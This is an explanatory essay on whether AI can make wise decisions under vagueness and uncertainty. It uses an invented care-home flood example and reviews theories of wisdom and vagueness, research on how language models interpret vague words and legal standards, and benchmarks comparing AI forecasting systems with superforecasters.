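# Whether AI can make wise decisions under vagueness and uncertainty, and whether it can do anything a human brain does

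## What makes a decision vague, uncertain or wise

Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers all ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) can make wise decisions. The question concerns choices that calculation alone does not seem to settle, because the rule that applies is vague, the probabilities are unknown, or the things at stake conflict. Sceptics hold that machines can calculate in such cases but cannot judge. Their opponents reply that human judgement comes from the brain, which is a physical system, and that a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. They add that machines have often done tasks that people had said they could never do. The debate today is mostly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and reason. Many now work as agents, which use tools to take a series of actions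 towards a goal.

### The care home

An invented example makes the difficulties easier to tell apart. An official is responsible for a care home with 80 frail residents, beside a river that may flood. A rule requires her to move them if there is a "serious risk". Moving them would cause one death on average. If they stay, 10 of them will die if the river floods, and nobody will die if it doesn't. The forecasters she consults put the probability of a flood at anywhere from 5% to 30%.

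Suppose first that the forecasters all said 20%, based on a long river record. The official would then face risk in the strict sense, meaning that she would know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Staying would lead to 10 × 0.20 = 2 expected deaths and moving to 1, so she should move if only deaths counted. In general, staying leads to 10*p* expected deaths, where *p* is the probability of a flood, so the two options have equal expected deaths when *p* is 10%.

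The forecasters' actual estimates fall on both sides of that point. At 5%, staying leads to half a death on average and is the better option. At 30%, it leads to three deaths on average and is much worse. If the official has no good reason to trust one forecaster over another, or to take the average, she is under radical uncertainty, which means that nobody can justify the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. Her list of outcomes is also open-ended. The access road may wash out while half the residents are on it, the receiving hospital may lose power, or the event that matters may be one she has not thought of.

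Economists often call unknown probabilities "ambiguity", but in ordinary use a sentence or situation is ambiguous when it has several distinct readings. The rule is ambiguous in the ordinary sense, because "serious risk" may mean a high chance that water enters the building or a high expected number of deaths. A 12% chance of flooding might count as a serious risk only on the second reading. The official can resolve the ambiguity by phoning whoever drafted the rule.

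A term is vague if it has borderline cases that no further fact seems to settle. Even if the drafter confirms that the phrase refers to the chance of flooding, and every forecaster agrees on 12%, it may still be unclear whether 12% is serious, although one in a million plainly is not and 60% plainly is. More hydrology will not settle this. The break-even point will not settle it either, because the rule uses the word "serious", not "above the level at which moving saves lives on average". The drafter can pick a number, but then she has written a new rule.

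Even with all of this settled, the decision still involves conflicting values. Some residents want to stay in rooms they have lived in for years and would accept some danger to do so. Others have dementia, and moving to an unfamiliar ward would confuse them for weeks. Values are incommensurable when no common scale measures them, so a calculation can't settle the choice between them. A resident's say over her last home and her chance of surviving the week may be incommensurable in this sense. A formula can always assign weights to both, but it is disputed whether anything makes one set of weights correct.

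### Wisdom as the management of strategies

A problem is ill-structured when optimisation cannot settle it because its goals, outcomes or probabilities are unclear. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of wisdom on such problems. The group includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell and the psychologists Nick Chater and Igor Grossmann. They argue that nobody would need wisdom if every problem had a correct answer and the necessary information were available. People need it for problems that resist analysis, and the article lists seven ways a problem can do this. The care-home cases in the right-hand column are invented additions to the example.

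| Kind of problem | Why analysis stalls | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | Values conflict and share no scale | Survival against a resident's wish to stay |
| Transformative | An outcome changes the preferences by which one would judge it | A resident who dreads the new home may come to prefer it |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes | The failure that matters is one nobody imagined |
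| Chaotic | Small initial differences grow large | A slight shift in the storm's track decides whether the bank holds |
| Nonstationary | The underlying process is changing | Building upstream has made the old flood records misleading |
| Out of distribution | The case lies far beyond experience | The river has never stood this high |
| Computationally explosive | The best answer needs infeasible resources | The 80 residents can leave in more than 10¹¹⁸ different orders |

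Four of the seven (radically uncertain, chaotic, nonstationary and out of distribution) are reasons why nobody can supply probabilities, so they all fall under radical uncertainty in the broad sense. Only the last row describes a shortage of computing power. Johnson and colleagues call the whole list "intractable", but computer scientists reserve that word for the last kind, where the resources needed to solve a problem grow too fast with its size for any feasible computer. "Ill-structured" is a safer name for the rest.

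On this account, people cope with such problems through two layers of strategy. Object-level strategies propose an answer. Some are heuristics, rules of thumb that use only a few pieces of information. These can beat elaborate optimisation when data are scarce, because a method that uses every detail of past cases tends to fit their random features too. Others are narratives, in which the official builds a causal story from what she knows of earlier floods and uses it to predict what will happen. The rest are formal procedures, such as summing expected deaths. These strategies often conflict. For example, "avoid the worst case" favours moving everyone, while "do not cause harm yourself" favours leaving them where they are.

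People choose among these methods through metacognition, the monitoring and steering of their own reasoning. An official with good metacognition notices that her sum needs a probability she does not have, and calls the river authority (Johnson and colleagues call this input-seeking). She decides whether to trust the sum, the story or the rule of thumb most in this case (conflict resolution). Before acting, she checks whether the answer makes sense, and rejects it if it would send 80 people over a bridge that floods first (outcome monitoring).

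Six skills support these processes, and Johnson and colleagues call them "perspectival metacognition" because they coordinate different points of view. Three mainly concern knowledge: intellectual humility (awareness of what one does and does not know), scenario flexibility (considering the various ways events could unfold) and context adaptability (seeing what makes a case like or unlike others). The other three are social skills: deferring to other people's expertise, seeking out their perspectives and balancing diverging interests. In the article's example, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, recognises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether anything unusual about the patient makes his expertise less useful, and then adopts his view. A doctor who remembered more cardiology but skipped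 those steps might well treat the patient worse.

Checking one's arithmetic is also metacognition, but of a kind suited to tasks with a clear right answer. Researchers have so far tested machines mostly on something close to this simpler kind, especially calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 70% likely, 70% of them happen. A well-calibrated system could still fail to notice whose interests it had left out.

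The account is a proposal in an opinion article, not an experimental result. It draws on earlier theories of wisdom and a survey of wisdom researchers. Its further claim that current AI is weakest in perspectival metacognition needs separate testing.

### Whether wisdom needs concern for others

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described practical wisdom as a true and reasoned capacity to act where human goods are at stake. It requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anybody healthy. He thought the young could be fine mathematicians but not practically wise, because particulars become familiar only through experience. *Aristotle's Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interprets him as also holding that no set of rules, however long, removes the need to deliberate.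 He distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has, which a bad man can use to calculate correctly and still bring a great evil on himself.

Psychologists at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development developed the Berlin model of wisdom. In *Wisdom*, Baltes and Staudinger (2000) define wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. Subjects think aloud about a life problem, and raters score their answers on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, practical knowledge of how to handle it, attention to the many contexts of a lifetime, tolerance of differing values, and the recognition and management of uncertainty. After some training, many people can rate the answers with high agreement. This is evidence that raters share a standard, but it does not yet show that people who score well make good decisions.

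These accounts differ on what makes someone wise. A newcomer with excellent habits of inquiry but no experience of floods or old age could do well by the criteria of Johnson and colleagues and badly by the other two. The accounts disagree more deeply about ends. For Aristotle, a person with bad ends is not practically wise, however well she reasons. Baltes and Staudinger leave room for differing values but include an explicit concern with virtue and the common good. Johnson and colleagues use no moral term in their definition, though they acknowledge that most models of wisdom treat concern for others as central. They suggest that wisdom and concern for others might go together because serving the common good may be the best policy, even for selfish people, when they deal repeatedly with the same partners or depend on their reputation.

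Concern for others would then often result from wisdom but not be part of it. The argument is weak in the care home case because frail residents can do little to reward or punish the official. If nobody else is watching, self-interest gives her little reason to care what happens to them.

Wisdom researchers met in Toronto in 2019 to agree on a common model. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate, Ardelt and colleagues, 2020) presented the resulting model, which defines wisdom as the morally grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, objected that the model did not explicitly define its moral component, and that its metacognitive component wrongly left out theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people think and feel. The model's authors also disagreed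 among themselves. According to *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* (Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues, 2021), Ardelt wanted compassionate love to have a distinct place in the model, while Brienza, another of its authors, doubted that wisdom requires moral grounding even in theory.

Kristjánsson and colleagues defend a modern version of Aristotle's view. They argue that metacognition alone is not enough, because learning how others see a situation neither shows which view is right nor moves anyone to act. But they also resist Ardelt's remedy of making compassion part of wisdom. If compassion is included, it is unclear why pride and righteous indignation should not be. And if wisdom is supposed to regulate the emotions, it is hard to see how an emotion could be part of what regulates them.

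For machines, there is a practical case for the narrower definition of wisdom as the abilities used to handle ill-structured problems well, including the ability to choose and check one's own methods. This definition leaves a system's aims as a separate question. A system might have all six perspectival skills and serve a bad end, and Aristotle would have called it clever rather than wise. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wise AI may care for the common good, since people with wise metacognition tend to do so. But that tendency was found in studies of humans, who also have affections and reputations, and it may not carry over to AI.

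### Three claims and the evidence for each

A person who says that AI cannot judge may mean present systems, any machine that people could feasibly build, or any possible machine. An in-principle claim is about what some possible machine could do, whatever it costs and whether or not anyone knows how to build it. If a present system does something, then a machine that does it is feasible and therefore possible, but a present system's failure doesn't show that every feasible or possible machine would fail. Today's LLMs could therefore mishandle every vague rule they are given without weakening the argument from the brain. That argument, even if sound, gives the official no reason to trust the LLM available to her.

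Evidence about present AI systems has to come from the measured performance of named systems at a stated date, preferably compared with that of capable people who had the same information. In forecasting, the most demanding comparison is with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts of world events were among the most accurate. Johnson and colleagues add that a test of wisdom must include as much detail as a real situation would, and that testers who borrow problems from published experiments must change the content, because the originals appear in the training data. They also want evaluators to judge the reasoning as well as the result.

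A good decision makes good use of what the decider knew, or could have found out, at the time. Judging it by its outcome alone can mislead, as the care home example shows. Suppose the chance of a flood really is 30%. Moving the residents then saves 2 lives on average, but seven times in ten there is no flood and the move only does harm. In those cases, an official who left residents in place without reading the forecast looks prudent, despite having decided badly. Aristotle also recognized that a person can arrive at the right act through a false step in reasoning, and he did not count this as good deliberation.

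Outcomes become informative over many cases. Across 100 such cases, always moving the residents would result in about 100 deaths, compared with about 300 if they always stayed. Forecasting provides this kind of evidence because one system can answer many questions that later events settle. A single evacuation does not, so the evaluator has to examine how the decision was made, which is also difficult. *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (Kaman, Sharma and Banerjee, 2025) asked 100 people to reason aloud about 13 pictured dilemmas and scored the transcripts by their phrases, with "I might be wrong" counting towards intellectual humility. The scores correlated only weakly with established wisdom scales, at about 0.20 to 0.22. An LLM can produce such phrases on request, so a better test is to add or remove a decisive fact and see whether the decision changes as it should.

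A working machine would prove the in-principle claim. Without one, the evidence is argument about what brains do and whether a computer could do the same, and a sceptic would have to identify something in judgement that no computation can supply. Whether people can build such a machine depends on the computing power, data and knowledge it would take, and on how fast these are growing. Doubts about a particular design also bear on whether people can build it, rather than on the in-principle claim. Johnson and colleagues consider the possibility that no amount of training will bring current models to human-level metacognition, much as no amount of exposure to language will get a squirrel to talk. Even if that is true, a different design could succeed.

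## Interpreting vague words and ambiguous situations

The care home rule depends on the vague word "serious". Ancient Greek philosophers used the paradox of the heap to show why vague words are difficult. Taking one grain from a heap of sand still leaves a heap, so a person who keeps taking single grains should end up with a heap of one grain. The same argument applies to floods. A 60% chance of flooding, or 600,000 in a million, is a serious risk. If one chance is serious, a chance lower by one in a million must be serious too, because such a small difference could hardly matter. But repeating this step 599,999 times leads to the false conclusion that a one-in-a-million chance is serious.

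### Four treatments of vagueness

Some philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, think that one of the steps is false. They hold that people's use of "serious" fixes an exact boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. A 12% chance therefore either is or isn't serious, and the official cannot find out which. On this view, a machine should treat the boundary like any other unknown quantity. If it considered every cut-off between 5% and 20% equally likely, it would put the probability that 12% is serious at 7/15, or about 47%. Nobody could check that estimate, because no flood or survey would reveal where the boundary lies.

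Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, think a vague word has many permissible cut-offs, and no fact makes any one of them correct. A statement is true if it holds on every permissible way of sharpening the word, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the permissible cut-offs for "serious" run from 5% to 20%. Then "12% is serious" is neither true nor false, but "if 12% is serious, so is 15%" is true, since it holds on every cut-off. The heap argument fails because it assumes that one small step never matters, and every sharpening has a cut-off where one does. A machine should answer yes at 60% and no at one in a million, and at 12% it should report that the rule doesn't settle the question. Critics object that "there is an exact cut-off" comes out true on this account even though no number is the cut-off, and that the range of permissible cut-offs has vague edges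 too.

Another approach gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that "12% is serious" might be true to degree 0.4. Each step of the heap argument is then almost completely true, but the shortfalls add up. Someone who knew every relevant fact would still assign 0.4, so it is not a probability. A machine could respond in proportion, for example by booking buses at 0.4 and moving the frailest residents at 0.6, but a decision to move everyone needs a threshold that the theory doesn't supply. The usual rules also, oddly, make some contradictions partly true. "12% is serious and 12% is not serious" gets the lower of the degrees of its two halves, 0.4 and 0.6, so it is true to degree 0.4.

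Contextualists think the standard for "serious" shifts with the purpose, the comparison and the conversation. Anyone comparing two nearly equal chances applies one standard to both, so the boundary never seems to fall between them. The mistake is to assume that the same standard holds across a whole series of such comparisons. A machine should therefore identify the rule's purpose before it assesses the number. A 12% chance of flooding may be serious for a home with 80 frail residents but not for an empty warehouse. Even so, it may remain unclear whether 12% is serious for that home on a particular night.

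None of these theories determines what the official should decide at 12%. They lead to different descriptions of the case, but someone still has to make a policy choice about how to treat borderline cases, which is different from discovering what the word means.

### How a language model picks up vague words

An LLM learns to use "serious" from examples, without any theory of vagueness. In pretraining, it learns to predict text written by a vast number of people. Writers use "serious risk" more often for a 40% chance than for a 1% chance, and the model's predictions come to reflect this. Insurers, campaigners and engineers have different thresholds for calling a risk serious, so the model learns a blend of their habits that varies with the surrounding text.

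This blend does not include a rule for answering borderline cases. Suppose 55% of writers would call a 12% chance serious. Asked whether such a chance is serious, a system could always say yes because most writers would, say yes 55% of the time, or report the split. All three are consistent with the same record of how people use the word. The answer a user gets depends on the prompt and on later training, in which developers reward some kinds of answer over others.

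In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to describe an LLM returning just one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. They use "ambiguity" to cover vagueness as well. According to them, the later training pushes models towards a single confident interpretation and penalises hedging. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books that depicted "sex acts", which state law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case, which a yes or no answer conceals. People also force borderline cases into categories, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that an LLM does so on a far larger scale, that users tend to treat its output as final, and that there is usually no procedure for contesting it. Their paper is conceptual, so evidence of how models behave has to come from experiments.

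*VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) compared models with people on "few", "a few", "some", "many" and "a lot of". In the study, 203 English speakers looked at photographs of 2 to 100 objects and used a slider to rate the accuracy of statements such as "There are a lot of apples in the image", giving 20,300 ratings of 1,089 images. Ratings for "many" rose with the number of objects and those for "few" fell. The researchers then measured the probability that five image-reading models assigned to the same statements. For the model closest to people, the correlation with human ratings was 0.52 for "many" and 0.30 for "few". Two of the models did not distinguish between the five expressions. For most models the pattern changed when the question no longer mentioned amounts, and results also differed when the researchers asked for ratings instead of measuring probabilities. These were small models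 from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful because it compares models with a spread of human ratings instead of assuming one right answer.

An agent has to turn vague words into actions. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, does this. The model received an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set a percentage. Tabach ran 6,620 trials using ten adverbs, from "slightly" to "drastically". When the instruction did not mention the current level, the ten adverbs produced only five median settings. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, and "drastically" and "dramatically" to 70%. "Moderately" led to 45%, which is lower than "slightly". The model carried out exact numerical requests without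 error, so operating the tool was not the problem.

When the instruction did give the current level, that level mattered much more than the adverb. When the level was 0% or 5%, strong words led to settings about 40 points higher than weak ones, but when it was 75%, all ten words led to 80%. A contextualist would expect some of this, since "considerably more" cannot mean the same increase when there is little room left. Context less easily explains the results at 89%, where "dramatically" led to no action in 29 of 30 trials while "drastically" led to an increase in 28 of 30.

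Tabach did not test people, who may also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same instruction, so the experiment does not show that the model is worse than a human assistant. He also did not test an instruction with no adverb, and 50% may be the model's response to any request for more.

### Ambiguous situations and ambiguous rules

For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 short prompts about romance, teachers, workplaces and friendships, in which the evidence did not settle what the other person meant. In one, a woman laughs at everything the user says all evening, then leaves without mentioning another meeting. The researchers gave each prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. By their criteria, only 9 of the 72 responses (12.5%) left the other person's meaning open.

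That figure depends heavily on how the researchers treated advice. They counted a response as open only if it acknowledged the uncertainty, did not settle on one interpretation and gave no advice that presupposed one. The other 63 responses all gave such advice, but only 29 of the full 72 settled on a single account of what had happened. In one case, Gemini recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation" with a friend who had not repaid a debt, and the researchers counted the response as not open. Yet asking the friend is also a good way to find out what happened, just as the official can phone whoever drafted her rule. One author did the coding, and the team did not check whether a second coder would agree or test human advisers. A more telling result is that the models' interpretations varied with who told the story. The models developed the narrator's interpretation in 36% of first-person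 prompts and 19% of third-person prompts about comparable situations.

Rules can be tested in a more controlled way, because researchers can ask many people to apply the same rule to the same cases. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule's ambiguity as the disagreement this produces. Each rater says whether the rule permits a case and whether it prohibits it. A rater who answers "permits" and "does not prohibit" scores 1, the reverse scores 0, and giving the same answer to both questions scores 0.5. If the average score for a case is *x*, the disagreement is 4*x*(1 − *x*), and the rule's overall score is the average over all the cases. If 30 raters split evenly between "permits" and "prohibits", the disagreement is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If they split 27 to 3, it is 0.36. It is also 1 if each of the 30 raters is undecided.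 The measure therefore combines ambiguity, vagueness and any disagreement caused by the raters' own politics.

Dong and colleagues first measured how much people disagree when they apply vague policies. They wrote 20 possible university policies on speech, ranging from platitudes about a "welcoming environment" to something close to the legal test for incitement. Thirty American adults, balanced by party, applied each policy to 20 real campus disputes. The researchers then had LLMs simulate raters with different backgrounds, and the resulting ranking of the policies by disagreement correlated at 0.48 with the human ranking. The correlation was much weaker when they asked an LLM to rate each policy's ambiguity directly. They also constructed a set of policies in which some sounded decisive but would divide readers, and the direct ratings put these policies in nearly the reverse order. A correlation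 of 0.48 on 20 policies in one field is modest, and the researchers designed the second set to defeat direct ratings. Still, the comparison suggests that an LLM predicts disagreement better when it works through concrete cases from several points of view than when it judges the wording alone.

### Vague standards in law

Lawmakers often leave standards vague on purpose. As Dong and colleagues explain, vague wording lets a rule adapt to circumstances its drafters did not foresee, gives officials discretion, and allows politicians who agree on a goal to postpone arguing about the details. But American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Dong and colleagues found no support for the idea that vagueness helps people agree, because in four online consultations in Taiwan and Austria, proposals that scored as more ambiguous did not reliably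 win more support across opposing groups. Those proposals came from members of the public, though, and bargaining between legislators may work differently.

A judge who applies a deliberately vague standard to a borderline case partly decides what the law will be. She has the authority to do so and must give reasons. It is less clear what an LLM's answer contributes. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. He reasoned that LLMs can predict how ordinary people use words because they train on such varied text. According to Elliott (2025), in *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments*, the answer did not affect the outcome. In Elliott's preliminary tests on the case, GPT-4 tended to apply the surface meaning of a rule and gave less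 weight to context.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested Newsom's reasoning. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 invented insurance disputes, for which earlier researchers had collected about 30 human judgments each. They phrased each question in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no", adding a negation, or asking whether the model disagreed with a statement. When asked the plain question, six models each gave the same answer in at least 92% of the disputes, so they can hardly have been responding to the facts. Verdicts stayed the same across all nine phrasings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some of the phrasings, such as disagreeing with a negative statement, are hard for people too.

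GPT-4 came closest to the human judgments. With the best phrasing and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, it matched the majority in 83% of disputes. Answering "covered" every time would have matched it in 61%. One of its worst errors concerned a sculptor whose paint-filled bathtub cracked and leaked through the floor. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought it covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered".

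Most of these models had little training beyond pretraining and instruction-following, because the researchers wanted to know whether large amounts of text were enough. The results therefore count against Newsom's argument more than against the newest systems. Purushothama and colleagues also report a follow-up by Petersen and others, in which GPT-5 with reasoning switched on gave fairly stable answers across phrasings. A judge could easily mistake that stability for accuracy, but the answers still did not correlate well with people's.

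Models can also change their answers when the wording of a question stays the same. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 hard questions from real cases and asked models which side should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed sides when asked the identical question again, even with randomness set as low as possible.

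People also disagree about what words mean, so a machine should not be held to a standard of perfect agreement. Purushothama and colleagues discuss a study in which Martínez tested GPT-4 on disputes over ordinary meaning that American courts had already decided. GPT-4 sided with the majority of laypeople in 78% of the disputes, while judges, lawyers and laypeople often disagreed with one another. Martínez concluded that LLMs can track the popular consensus at least as well as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong.

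Agreement with a majority can also hide a legitimate alternative. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLMs graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking regulations gave no guidance, two examiners interpreted them one way and the third another, and both interpretations were coherent. Twenty-two of the LLMs were at or near the majority's position, and only one was close to the third examiner's. Two examiners against one is weak evidence about the profession, but a developer who chose the LLM that best matched the panel would have unintentionally removed the minority interpretation.

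Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen object to AI judging even where the AI is accurate. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), they argue that an LLM that reports a law's ordinary meaning replaces the judge's decision about what the law is with a prediction of many people's subjective judgments, biases included. They consider this politically illegitimate because it cuts short human discretion. Their reasoning also counts against letting a perfect opinion poll decide a case, although Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during argument that polling 100 ordinary speakers of English would be the most useful way to settle questions of ordinary meaning.

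Their argument is strong against handing the decision over to an LLM, but weaker against a judge who consults one as she would a dictionary and then gives her own reasons, at least if she knows how unreliable it is. Because the argument concerns who has the authority to decide, it leaves open whether a machine could interpret a vague standard well. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes a related objection, that even a correct prediction of a good judge's ruling would come from correlations in legal texts. That objection might not apply to a machine that reached verdicts differently. Cox (2026), however, questions arguments for human judges based on their ability to explain their decisions, because human judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do.

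### Missing a borderline case and being trained to answer

If an LLM answers "yes, 12% is serious", it may have no information that the case is borderline, or it may have that information but give a definite answer because its training or the prompt favours one. The user sees the same "yes" in both cases. An LLM that misses borderline cases needs better information about how people apply the word, but one that has learned to give definite answers might say the case is borderline if it were trained with different rewards or asked a different question.

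Many of the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The people who judged the insurance disputes could choose "can't decide", but Purushothama and colleagues offered the models only two answers. They found that instruction training made some models much more decisive. The probability that OLMo gave to "covered" ranged from 0.19 to 0.56 across the disputes before this training, and from 0.00 to 0.99 after it. This fits a trained habit, although the researchers warn that such probabilities do not measure confidence. GPT-4's answer about the paint-filled bathtub looks more like a failure to recognise how people would read the policy, since it contradicted what most people said.

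A better test is to ask a system for its own answer and for the share of readers who would say yes, then compare that estimate with survey results. Earlier work by Waldon and others on the same disputes came close to this. InstructGPT, a 2022 model, overestimated how much people agreed, but a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the error. This suggests the model had some of the relevant information but did not use it by default.

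Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system, outlined by Dave Wilner, that makes use of an LLM's inconsistency. The LLM judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy, and posts that get conflicting verdicts go to the people who write the policy. This works only if the verdicts conflict on the cases that divide people. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only 5 of the 138 insurance disputes. If paraphrasing a policy changed its verdicts as often, the system would have sent the other 133 disputes to the policy writers. A model whose verdicts rarely change with rewording would send almost none, even if people were evenly split on many of them.

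## Estimating the chances of future events

A flood forecast can address a precise question, such as whether water will enter the care home before Sunday, so nobody has to decide what counts as a "serious" flood. Everyone will know the answer on Sunday. Researchers can put hundreds of questions like this to people and AI systems and compare their accuracy.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

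Squaring the error gives the official the best expected score when she reports the chance she believes. Suppose she believes that the chance of a flood is 30%. If she reports 0.3, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she reports 0.5 or 0.1 instead, it is 0.25, which is worse. Using the plain distance between her forecast and the outcome would not reward honesty in this way, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Her expected distance is 0.42 if she reports 0.3 but only 0.30 if she reports 0, so she would do best by reporting that a flood is impossible.

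A good Brier score requires more than calibration. Suppose 21 of 70 rivers flood. A forecaster who says 0.3 for every river is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another says 0.8 for 20 of the rivers, of which 16 flood, and 0.1 for the other 50, of which 5 flood. She is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.11, because she can tell which rivers are more likely to flood.

### How an AI forecasting system works

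An LLM's training data ends months before people use the model, so developers build forecasting systems that first search for recent information. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes one built by the company FutureSearch. The blogger asked it how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. Its explanation was that several unlikely things would all have to happen, including the development of vaccines or sprays against more than 200 viruses and their wide use against a mild illness. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reviewed its own contests and outside research, and cites a live test in which removing search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times worse.

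The system then needs a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. If the care home's river has flooded in 6 of the last 60 winters, the base rate is 10% a winter, and the system adjusts it for the current water level and weather. Metaculus uses the same prompt for all its own bots, instructing the LLM to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The LLM must also put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. Of the 15 best bots in an autumn 2025 tournament, 40% calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of the prize-winners. The base rates may not have caused the better results, because careful developers probably did other things well too.

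Most systems produce several forecasts and combine them. Suppose three runs give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the event does not happen. Their Brier scores average 0.137, but their mean forecast of 0.3 scores 0.09. Averaging cancels some of the errors that differ between runs but not the errors they share, so some developers mix LLMs from different companies. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) describes two approaches. Elon Musk's company xAI ran an early version of its Grok 4.20 model eight times with search tools and averaged the results. The start-up Cassi collected forecasts from two OpenAI models, then had another LLM examine the reasoning and produce a final forecast.

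Finally, many developers adjust the resulting forecast. If events that a system gave a 70% chance have happened 80% of the time, a correction fitted to its past forecasts will move its later 70% forecasts towards 80%. Metaculus found that this kind of correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Cassi omits the correction because it finds that current LLMs are already well calibrated. Some developers also forbid forecasts very close to 0 or 1, because a bot that misreads a question and makes a near-certain forecast can lose a season's gains on that one question.

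In such systems, the developers choose much of the method in advance. Metaculus estimated that a good procedure around an LLM improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in LLMs. A good score therefore shows that the whole system estimates probabilities well, but it is weaker evidence that the LLM could have chosen the method itself, an ability that is part of wisdom as defined earlier.

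### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-commercial group whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

 

It has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from public records, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its recent average. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. Each kind counts for half of the overall score.

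In July 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered questions sampled from a set of 200. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.096 for the superforecasters' median forecast and 0.121 for the public's. The best LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, even though its prompt included the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction markets.

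Newer AI systems answer newer questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. A forecaster who scores 0.20 where the market scored 0.25 gets −0.05, and one who scores 0.06 where the market scored 0.02 gets +0.04, so the first did better despite the worse raw score. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together from everyone's results. It then converts the results back to the Brier scale.

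*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that by October 2025 the best LLM, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Compared with always saying 50%, the superforecasters' error was 68% lower and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The institute then let outside teams enter systems of any design, and by January 2026 the entries from xAI and Cassi trailed the superforecasters by 0.017.

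In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Cassi's system was the best of them, and on market questions it ranked above the superforecasters, which the institute said no model had done before. A test for a difference in overall accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

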